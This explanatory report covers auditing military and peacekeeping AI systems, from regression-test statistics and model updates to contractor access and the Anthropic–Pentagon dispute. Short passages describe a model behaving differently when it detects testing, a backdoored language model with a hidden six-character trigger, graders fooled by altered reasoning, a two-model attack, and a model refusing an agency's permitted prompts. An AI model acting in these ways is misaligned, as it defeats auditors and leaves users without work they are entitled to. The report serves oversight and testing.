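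Missions have far less capacity for testing than the US armed forces, which have their own test agencies and ranges. The UN appears to have no equivalent. According to Sarfati, the headquarters team that leads the digital transformation of peacekeeping depends mostly on voluntary funding. OIOS found that digital projects elsewhere in the Secretariat also relied heavily on money from outside the regular budget.

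The most useful tests of mission tools are cheap and don't require a test range. An auditor can check a forecast of violence on an ordinary computer, using dated records to see whether it is more accurate than assuming that last month's violence will continue. To test a speech tool, an auditor needs a few hours of transcribed audio in each language and native speakers to label it.

The auditor should also compare the program with the people who already give warnings. Missions employ local liaison assistants, who collect reports of threats from village security committees, and Duursma and Karlsrud want any data-driven system to supplement such networks. In a silent trial, the assistants could name 20 villages each month, as the program does. If they were right 14 times and the program 13, the program might still be worth buying, provided it named villages they had missed.

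## How long does an audit stay valid when the system is updated or changes as it works?

An audit is evidence about the version tested, so it stays valid only while the system in use behaves like that version. A language model on a supplier's servers may change overnight, while a detector on an isolated laptop may run unchanged for years, even as the terrain and the enemy change.

| What can change | Example | Would the unit know? |
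|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer retrains the detector on footage of snow | Usually, because the developer issues a new version |
| Prompts and thresholds | The integrator lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 | Often not, because this is a setting and not a release |
| Data feeds | New camera software sharpens the image | Only if the camera's maker also tells the detector's users |
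| Surrounding software | A security patch replaces the video decoder | Yes, but perhaps not that the patch affects the detector |
| A model that its supplier hosts | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Only if the supplier announces it |
| An agent's memory and tools | The agent stores a wrong conclusion and relies on it the next day | Probably not, because nobody has released anything |

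When someone declares a change, officials can decide whether to test again. Version records and file hashes reveal many undeclared changes to files and settings. A unit cannot check a hosted model this way because it never holds the model's files. It can instead send the model the same hundred questions every week and compare the answers, but it may miss a change that affects other questions.

According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no vendor can modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. Someone would still have to find out what an approved modification does.

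### Why a small update can affect unrelated tasks

Suppose a simple detector scores each object by averaging the sharpness of its outline and the darkness of its shadow. It draws a box around any object that scores at least 0.60. A dusty truck in the desert has an outline of 0.5 and a shadow of 0.9, so it scores 0.70 and gets a box. A truck in snow under an overcast sky has an outline of 0.9 and a shadow of 0.1, so it scores 0.50 and the detector misses it.

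The developer retrains the detector on snow, and the weights become 0.8 for the outline and 0.2 for the shadow. The truck in snow now scores 0.74. But the desert truck's score falls to 0.58 and the truck disappears from the screen, although nobody meant to change how the detector performs in the desert.

A real model has millions of weights, and most of them affect many different outputs, so retraining the model for one task can disturb its performance on others. Changing a language model's prompt can have similar side effects. For example, an instruction to write shorter summaries might make the model omit the date of an intelligence report.

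### How a regression test works

A regression test repeats earlier tests on the changed system to see whether anything has become worse:

1. Testers keep a fixed set of labelled cases, along with the old version's output for each.
2. They run the new version on the same cases and the same hardware.
3. They list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and look for a pattern.
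4. They apply a rule, written beforehand, for how much loss is acceptable.

The list in step 3 can show changes that don't appear in the total. If the new build finds ten vehicles that the old one missed, and misses ten that the old one found, recall stays the same, but all ten new misses might be trucks in scrub.

The number of cases depends on how small a decline the testers want to detect. Suppose they want to notice if recall falls from 90 per cent to 85. They accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the power). If they test each version on a separate random sample, the number of vehicles per version is about

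n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and are set by the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 vehicles per version. A test with 200 vehicles per version, the size of build 12's original test, would detect the fall only about one time in three.

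The testers can usually manage with fewer if both versions face the same vehicles, because a case that both get right or both get wrong has no effect on the difference. The number then depends on the share of cases, s, on which exactly one version is right:

n ≈ 7.84 × s / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 8 per cent of all vehicles are found only by the old build and 3 per cent only by the new one, then s is 0.11 and the test needs about 345 vehicles. If the two builds' mistakes were unrelated, s would be 0.22, and testing both builds on the same vehicles would not reduce the number needed. Both formulas assume independent cases, so 345 frames of the same five trucks are not enough. They also apply to one group at a time, so a separate check for trucks in scrub needs a few hundred cases of its own.

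A test of an updated system should require the confidence interval for the change in performance to exclude any fall the unit could not accept. Finding no statistically significant difference between the versions is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose that, in a test of 345 vehicles, the new version gets ten right that the old one got wrong and ten wrong that the old one got right. The estimated change is zero, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which rules out a fall of 5 points.

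Testers should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the authority approved. If they compare only consecutive versions, they could miss a one-point drop in recall at each of ten updates, which together would lower it from 90 to 80 per cent.

With language models, testers also have to allow for answers varying from run to run. If the old version answered a question correctly nine times in ten, one wrong answer from the new version is weak evidence of a decline. The testers should ask each version the same question several times and compare the rates of correct answers.

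### What happens when testers reuse the test set

A test set becomes less informative as developers learn from it. Suppose build 12 misses a vehicle in 20 of 200 test clips, and the tester shows those 20 to the developer, who adds similar footage to the training data. The next build finds the vehicle in 15 of the 20 and still finds it in the other 180, so its recall on the test set rises from 90 per cent to 97.5. On footage that nobody has used before, recall might have risen only to 92.

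The developer can also tune the system to a test without seeing the clips, by keeping only the changes that raise the score. Part of the gain will be luck, as it is when choosing the best of 20 builds. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" slows this tuning but does not stop it.

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing forbids sharing the independent test set with developers and expects the set to grow over time. New cases make it harder to tune a model to the test. But if the set changes every year, testers cannot tell whether a lower score means a worse model or harder cases, so they should keep a core of old cases and report results on old and new cases separately.

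New cases are also hard to obtain. A programme that updates monthly and runs each regression test on 345 vehicles not used in earlier tests needs more than 4,000 a year. A peacekeeping mission that forecasts attacks on villages cannot create new cases and has to wait for events.

### When US rules require another test

The manual leaves the criteria for new tests after fielding to each programme manager, but it requires the test strategy to list the measures that testers must re-evaluate as new sensors, data feeds or threats appear. The strategy must also include a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Test plans must explain when and how often developers train the models, and which regression tests are required when they do.

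Testers must support monitoring of fielded systems, including the ability to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. The manual gives no figure for how large a change or decline requires a new test. It excludes generative AI, so none of these duties applies to language models.

Programs that mainly deliver software normally follow the software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules that the Pentagon introduced in 2020 to allow frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's guidance suits AI. They traced two programs through its planning phase: a hypothetical one that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets at sites with poor communications, and an ordinary flight-planning program. They rated the guidance in five areas as explicit, partial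 or absent.

For the targeting program, only testing was rated explicit, and that rating relied on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Data, cybersecurity and traceability, human oversight, and management after fielding were all rated partial. For management after fielding, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gives agencies a basis for continued monitoring, returning to earlier versions, and setting standards that a new version must meet before deployment. But Lugo and Davis found no standard method for detecting a decline and no threshold for retraining or reapproving a model. They warn that a project team might therefore process an important model change as an ordinary software update. The flight planner did not have this problem, because its rules were known and its data came from established sources.

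The study identifies gaps in written guidance but does not examine what programmes do in practice. One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the study's coverage ends before development begins. Its list of the main governing documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits the operational test manual, which applies to every acquisition pathway. The manual contains a clear duty to set triggers, so the rating may be slightly harsh, but the manual does not supply the missing thresholds. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which planning documents would have to define the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and new approval.

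### The 30-day target for new models

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases (Department of War, 2026). The department's chief AI office must also report deployment speed for its priority projects every month, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

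The memorandum says commercial models are improving so fast that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". It describes military AI as a race in which the speed of learning is decisive, and calls for updates to reach troops faster than an enemy can adapt. It also tells officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification.

There is a good case for frequent updates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports the views of Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He expects updates within hours or days, and argues that a model that isn't updated during a war will become outdated and be defeated by enemy countermeasures, which could make it worse than having no AI. If a new build would find 90 per cent of vehicles and the old one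 finds 60, every month of testing delays that improvement. But Shanahan also called it risky to field systems as fast as possible out of fear of losing to China, because some will not work as intended.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. A computer can run a regression test on recorded cases in hours. Ten live runs a day would give 300 trials, and if none failed, the failure rate would probably be below 1 per cent. It is hard to recruit 40 analysts, run them through normal shifts with the new model and analyse the results in that time. The 30 days also have to cover installation and security approval, and War on the Rocks reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months.

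Having more suppliers also increases the testing load. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight companies with frontier models authorised for its most secret networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. War on the Rocks argues that rushed evaluation defeats the purpose of the target, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then stop using it.

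The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum also calls for both rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors and assurance that fielded systems are robust and controllable. These aims are compatible if approval depends on the task. The department could release a new model within 30 days for drafting routine documents and keep using the older, tested version for targeting until the longer tests of the new one are complete.

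### Agents that change without an update

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether current methods are good enough to keep such promises.

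They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents. For three of the groups, they wrote ten claims that an assurance case would need to support.

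| Group | Assumptions behind existing tests | Claims to support for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes; they know the inputs in advance; the set of connected tools is fixed | The agent has a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps; software checks high-consequence actions against rules first |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; evidence stays current until somebody declares a change; the objective is fixed | Testers can separate a real change from normal variation; they can trace its cause; corrections reach every affected part in time |
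| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Testers have measured how the whole departs from its parts; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace failures; they can detect unexpected joint behaviour |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Not assessed |

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both in a class called "reassignments" and tests one example of that class may never examine the dangerous one.

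In another scenario, audit evidence becomes outdated without a software update. An agent keeps a record of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside real observations without marking which is which. After several watches, old guesses influence its behaviour, and the officer on duty cannot identify them. No existing rule requires a new test because the software version is the same. Erasing the memory would restore the tested state, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted from the agent.

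Errors also accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because each step uses the results of the last.

Several agents working together can fail even if each passes its own test. One may plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, each correctly but on a different timetable. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either one alone. The experiment was a deliberate attack, not a test of a command system, but it shows that test results for individual components may not hold for the combined system.

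The paper concludes that the public evidence cannot support broad claims about how an agent system will behave, but that four narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature.

- **A bounded mission.** Developers of driverless cars define the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed, and testers sample from that list. Commanders could do the same for an agent's role, but a battlefield is harder to describe, and the enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits.
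- **Correct steps as well as a correct answer.** Testers examine the log to see which sources and tools the agent used, and in what order. Another language model can help to grade long logs, but such graders are unreliable. In one experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The paper considers them better suited to exploration than to certification.
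- **Rules that software enforces.** A checker blocks certain actions, such as sending an order without prior authorisation. This works for clear limits. It cannot establish that a plan reflects the commander's intent.
- **Measured variation.** Testers run the same task many times from the same starting memory and record how much the results differ. They can then judge whether a later difference is unusual.

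The paper is a review. The researchers tested no agents and inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. They saw only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command. The researchers left out supervisability because assessing it requires studies of human operators. Until such studies exist, they write, the promise of human oversight is based on an operator being present, without evidence of what the operator does.

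The argument also applies less strongly to an agent that works alone, uses a fixed list of tools and erases its memory after each task. Such an agent would put far fewer of the eight assumptions in doubt, and an approving authority could require those limits.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a recent result may not predict its behaviour in use.

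### Freezing the version or agreeing changes in advance

The simplest way to keep audit evidence valid is to continue using the version that testers examined. With a hosted model, this requires a local copy or a supplier's commitment to keep the old version available. A unit with poor communications stays on the same version almost by default because updates cannot reach it, but it also cannot receive urgent repairs. If 50 outposts update only when a courier brings a disk, they may be using several versions at once, and headquarters needs evidence for each.

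Freezing a system does not require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was really there. But it does not keep performance constant, because the conditions the system works in still change, for example when it snows.

For an agent with memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy in its approved state, and periodically giving both the same sample of live inputs. The differences show how far the accumulated memory has altered the agent's behaviour, but not which of the two is right, since the working agent may have information the twin lacks. At a remote site, the twin must run on local hardware, or the unit must save inputs for a later comparison.

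Approving authorities can also agree in advance how to handle particular kinds of change. The paper cites US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets medical-device makers get approval for a limited range of future modifications. For the vehicle detector, the authority might let a unit move the threshold between 0.55 and 0.65, a range that testers have already measured. It might accept a retrained model of the same design after a regression test on 345 vehicles, but require a new audit for a new type of camera.

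Such a scheme should decide only which test a change needs. Every change needs some test, because even a small change to the weights can have large effects. Some systems change on a schedule. For example, a program that forecasts attacks may be retrained every month on new incident records. The auditor then has to test the updating procedure on data from past years, and approve both the procedure and limits on how far each new version may differ from the last.

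To test an update on site, a unit with poor communications links needs the test cases, the scoring software and someone qualified to run them. Shanahan suggested training people to test AI at unit level during a war, perhaps with a special badge. But this would send copies of a secret test set to many places, where developers or the enemy might obtain them. Without verified labels for local data, the unit can run only the old labelled cases, which cannot show how the update performs in new terrain.

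### Staged fielding and monitoring

In staged fielding, a few units receive the new version first. The safest first stage is a silent trial, in which the new version runs but analysts still see only the old version's boxes. This also reduces labeling. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 clips, people need to examine only those 150 to learn which version is better. If the new version is right on 100 and the old one on 50, the new version is probably better. The comparison does not reveal vehicles that both versions missed.

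A site with poor network links needs enough computing power to run both versions and a disk to record where they disagree, which a courier can collect. If nobody can establish whether the disputed detections were correct, introducing the update in stages can still reveal crashes, delays and sudden increases in the number of detections, but not which version is more accurate. A peacekeeping mission could introduce a new forecasting program in one district first, but a month with two attacks would provide almost no evidence of how well it forecasts.

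Monitoring continues after every unit has the system, but its main limitation is again the supply of labels. When targets are rare, it can find large failures quickly but small ones only very slowly. Suppose a unit treats build 12's recall of 90 per cent as exact and checks a random sample of field clips, with the same significance and power as before. It needs about 315 vehicles to detect a fall to 85 per cent. If one half-minute clip in 100 shows a vehicle, someone has to examine more than 260 hours of video. Detecting a fall to 60 per cent takes only about 16 vehicles, or 13 hours of video.

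The unit can get some labels with little effort by recording where its own trucks are and checking whether the detector marks them. If 20 pass under the drone each week, the unit will have 315 cases after about 16 weeks. However, these trucks are a poor substitute for vehicles whose drivers are hiding. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same few trucks will appear repeatedly.

Poor links hinder monitoring less. A day's counts of boxes and scores take up a few kilobytes, which even a weak radio link can carry, while the video stays on a local disk. Headquarters can compare these counts between units and with earlier weeks. Richard and colleagues warn against relying on a baseline that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour, because it can hide a slow decline. The monitoring software should also compare each week's counts with a fixed reference from the time of approval.

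### Expiry dates for evidence

An approval can state when its evidence expires. The date should depend on how fast performance tends to decline and how far the test result was above the required minimum. Suppose tests on later footage suggest that recall falls by about one point a month, and the unit needs at least 85 per cent. If a test on 200 vehicles measures recall at 90 per cent, the margin of error is 4 points, so the true figure may be only 86 per cent. The evidence should then expire after one month, not the five that the measured figure alone would allow. A larger test, with 800 vehicles, would reduce the margin of error to 2 points and allow three months.

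Past decline in performance is a poor guide when conditions change suddenly, so the approval should also list events that end it early. For the detector, these might include a new camera, a move to another region or the first snow. For an agent, the authority could limit how long it accumulates memory or require a new test when someone connects another database. For a peacekeeping forecast, a new ceasefire or the departure of a large contingent would be a good reason to check again.

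Anyone can read an expiry date on the approval without communications or ground truth, but renewing the evidence may require both. The authority should therefore decide beforehand what a unit that is cut off should do when the approval expires. Automatic shutdown could leave troops without a system in the middle of an operation, while automatic renewal would make the date meaningless. For the detector, the approval might let analysts keep using its boxes as prompts to look closer, forbid strikes based on them, and allow one two-week extension if the detector still marks the unit's own trucks. Richard and colleagues want someone to take responsibility for the uncertainty that tests cannot remove, so the approval should also name the official who must grant or refuse that extension.

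## What can an auditor check when a contractor builds or runs the system?

Much of the evidence an audit needs belongs to a company. The developer of build 12 may own the weights, keep the training clips on its own servers and employ the engineer who sets the threshold. An auditor can check only what the company chooses to share or the contract requires it to share.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can check | What rests on trust |
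|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own report | Whether the figures are complete and agree with one another | That the tests took place as described and no bad results are missing |
| Queries to the system | Error rates, delays and refusals on the auditor's own cases | That users will get the same version, and that the system treats test queries like any others |
| Weights and software | The exact version, and its behaviour in as many offline tests as the auditor wants | What the model learned from, and how many other versions the supplier tried |
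| Training data | Leakage, labelling errors and missing terrain | That the list is complete and really produced this model |
| Field logs | What the system and its users did in practice | That logging was always on and recorded everything that matters |
| Staff | Why the team made its choices, and which weaknesses it knows about | The staff's memory and candour |

A buyer can have some of these without the others. For example, an army may hold every field log but have no right to see the model's weights.

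An auditor can check some claims from a written report alone. If a contractor reports a recall of 90.3 per cent on 200 vehicles, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Each vehicle counts for half a percentage point, so the nearest possible results are 90 and 90.5 per cent.

With query access, an auditor can run the buyer's own clips through the system and measure its errors without relying on the supplier's figures. A supplier could recognise the auditor's account and send the queries from it to a better model, so the auditor should send some queries from ordinary user accounts.

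Queries are a poor way to find behaviour that somebody has hidden. Suppose a saboteur has trained a language model to give false answers whenever a prompt contains a particular six-character code of letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such codes, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the right one. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input affect the output most, but no known method is certain to find the code.

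A test score can be misleadingly high if the test includes data the system was trained on. Suppose a supplier reports that its detector found 180 of 200 vehicles. The auditor compares the flight numbers with the supplier's list of training data and learns that 100 of the vehicles came from training flights. The detector found 98 of those 100, but only 82 of the others, so the relevant score for new flights is 82 per cent rather than 90. To confirm that the model was trained on the listed data, the auditor would have to train it again, which is far too expensive for a large language model.

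Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the team gave up testing in fog after two bad days. The auditor should talk to engineers separately and ask for a file that supports each answer.

### What keeps auditors out

Trade secrets are the most familiar obstacle to an audit. A supplier has a legitimate reason to guard its model's weights, because a rival that obtained them could run the model without paying to develop it. The buyer also needs to keep its test clips secret, because they lose their value once the developer has seen them. One solution is to run the test on a computer that neither side controls alone and release only the scores.

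Without security clearance, neither an auditor nor the engineer who is supposed to fix a detector can examine classified footage on which it failed. Getting clearance takes time. Anthropic, Claude's developer, went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon granted it a top-secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

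Subcontractors make access harder still. The Pentagon has used Claude through other companies' platforms, and cloud providers have taken part in testing it. A right to inspect the platform company's records does not by itself let the auditor inspect those of the model's developer or the cloud provider. To extend that right to them, the main contract has to require it in every subcontract.

The buyer may also have failed to buy the data rights it needs, which are permissions to use, copy or share data and software that a contractor supplies or produces. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four US agencies. Four of the acquisitions were military, including Maven. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge.

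Officials at the disaster agency FEMA bought software that finds damaged buildings in aerial images. They could not share its output with other federal and state bodies because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. For another FEMA project, which used generative AI to help write disaster plans, officials saved time by placing an order under an existing contract. That limited the terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

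An auditor can report that a vendor missed a target only if the contract sets one. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. They then found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and have since been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts.

GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they do not represent all federal purchases. The study examined how agencies buy AI, not how accurate the systems are. Much of the evidence is officials' own accounts, but they had little reason to invent failures in their own projects. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI acquisitions. For example, FEMA staff never documented that the damage software had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, so colleagues elsewhere could not learn of it from the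 file. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

### Benchmarks that the supplier chose

A supplier can mislead with accurate figures. Suppose a company tests its detector on ten kinds of terrain and gets recalls of 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 90, 84, 78, 70 and 58 per cent, an average of 84. If its brochure covers only the six best results, the average it reports is 92.

Buyers cannot compare two suppliers on benchmarks the suppliers chose themselves, since one may have tested on deserts and the other on harbours. Buyers should ask each supplier for a list of every benchmark it ran, including those it left out of its brochure. But buyers can rarely confirm that the list is complete, so a test on their own data is better.

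According to GAO, the White House budget office recommended in April 2025 that agencies conducting independent evaluations use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble field data as closely as possible. Maven's officials awarded small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. This costs more at first, because the government pays for products it will not keep, but it lets the government compare the vendors' results while it can still decline to buy more.

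### A tested model inside an untested system

An integrator who connects a tested model to new data feeds and screens creates a new system. Each company may have tested its own part properly, but no one may have tested the whole system.

For example, a drone camera produces images that are 1,920 pixels wide and show a strip of ground 960 metres across. The integrator shrinks them to 640 pixels wide so that the detector can keep up. The detector correctly marks a truck at pixel 400, which is 600 metres from the left edge of the scene. The map software treats this as pixel 400 of the full-size image and places the truck 200 metres from the edge, so a patrol would look for it 400 metres from where it is.

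The developer's test would miss this error because the box is in the right place on the small image. The map company's test would also miss it if its engineers used full-size sample images. Testing the whole system, from the camera to the map, with one truck at a known position would expose the error in minutes.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use by giving it prompts that imitate real applications and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human responses. This evaluation covers only the model, so a targeting platform that combines the model with intelligence feeds, stored instructions and a map also needs to be tested as a whole.

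Two versions of a model sold under one name can behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national-security customers, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. An auditor could not have predicted those refusals from a good result for the national-security version.

The contract should require one named party to test the complete system, and give that party access to every component. The integrator is the natural choice because it knows how the parts fit together. But it also has an interest in delivering on time, so the buyer should repeat at least the most important tests.

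### When company staff run the system

After delivery, some contractors' staff may tune the model, host it on company servers or operate it in the field. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the GAO study said that the quality of the vendor's service affects performance more than the quality of the algorithm. If they are right, an audit of the software alone misses the larger influence on performance.

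When a contractor's staff help run the system, a test measures their work as well as the equipment. If a company engineer corrects the camera settings during a trial whenever the light changes, the detector's score depends partly on those corrections, and the unit should not expect the same result after the engineer leaves. Testers should use the people who will do the work in the field, under the conditions the contract provides for, and repeat part of the test when the company replaces them.

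UN missions have used contractors to fly surveillance drones. In December 2013 the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began flying unarmed Falco drones, which the Italian company Selex ES supplied and operated under contract. Such drones do not necessarily use machine learning, but if the operator adds software that marks vehicles or people in the video, the mission is using an AI system it did not buy. Before the first flight, the mission needs to know which software runs in the company's ground station, who can change it, and whether mission analysts receive the original video or only the marked version.

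Contractor operation changes several parts of an audit.

- Logs. The company's computers create them, and the company may delete them when the contract ends. The buyer needs its own copy, delivered while operations continue.
- Training. Company operators may know the equipment better than soldiers do, but not the mission's rules or the local signs of danger. The auditor should test both kinds of knowledge.
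- Incident reports. The people who report a failure work for the company that may lose money over it.
- Responsibility. The state or mission that hired the company needs someone with the authority and knowledge to stop the system, and company staff need to know who that is.

A contractor can have a strong financial incentive to conceal failures. If it loses $50,000 for each failure it reports, and the buyer discovers only one in ten concealed failures, the penalty for concealment must exceed $500,000 before honest reporting costs less. Reducing the contractor's loss from reporting may work better than raising the fine. The buyer can also compare the contractor's reports with an independent record. If the flight recorder shows 40 lost video links in a month and the contractor reported 25, an auditor can ask about the other 15.

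The Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding statement by governments on private military companies, affirms that states keep their obligations under international law when they contract out an activity. But an investigator may struggle to find out who made a mistake if a soldier chose the area, a company operator steered the camera, and a company engineer had changed the software the day before.

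### What the supplier can see after delivery

A supplier's ability to notice misuse or failure depends on where the system runs. Microsoft's 2025 review of its services to the Israeli military is a useful case because the company ran some of the computers involved.

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI products to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. That August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review and in September said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry.

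Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and, out of respect for customer privacy, had not looked at the customer's content. Such records can show how much storage a customer bought and which services it used, but not whose calls were in the files. The May statement was therefore weak evidence that no misuse had occurred. The public learned only from journalists that there was reason to look for misuse.

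Anthropic could see even less of what the Pentagon did with Claude. It could not see the prompts or the risk scores that the government version kept for them. Its usage policy forbade certain uses, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the policy a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. When a supplier in this position reports no known misuse, an auditor learns almost nothing about how the system was used.

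### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The limits in that policy led to a public conflict in 2026. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it based both limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor.

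The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits on operations, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic had proposed having officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

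On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about the designations.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the law in question concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

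On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the law at issue covers manipulation by "any person" and, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what the company does.

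Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. It argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts, but the California court's injunction blocks the other designation.

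Technical checks could settle only part of this argument. A buyer can confirm that a supplier has no route into a deployed model by running the model on an isolated network and comparing file hashes, and can measure how often it refuses authorised tasks by giving it several hundred of them. But no test can rule out a hidden function in any supplier's model, for the reason given earlier. Nor can an audit decide whether a company should be able to limit what a government does with its product.

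Developers' limits on military use are also hard to check. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. An auditor would need the usage logs to establish whether users keep to those terms, or to any other developer's.

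More immediately, the dispute means that each model replacing Anthropic's needs its own tests, even if the screens and data feeds stay the same. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to complete a fast-tracked migration.

### Contract terms that would help

A buyer can use the contract to secure the access that an auditor will need later. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) make this argument for armed forces in general in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They reviewed policy documents and research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected procurement officials and other experts. They conclude that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and that contracts should specify what a supplier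 must deliver and prove.

They also found it hard to establish how states that have promised responsible military AI carry out those promises when they buy it. Their report is therefore better evidence of a gap than of a working remedy, and it does not compare purchases made with and without strong contract terms.

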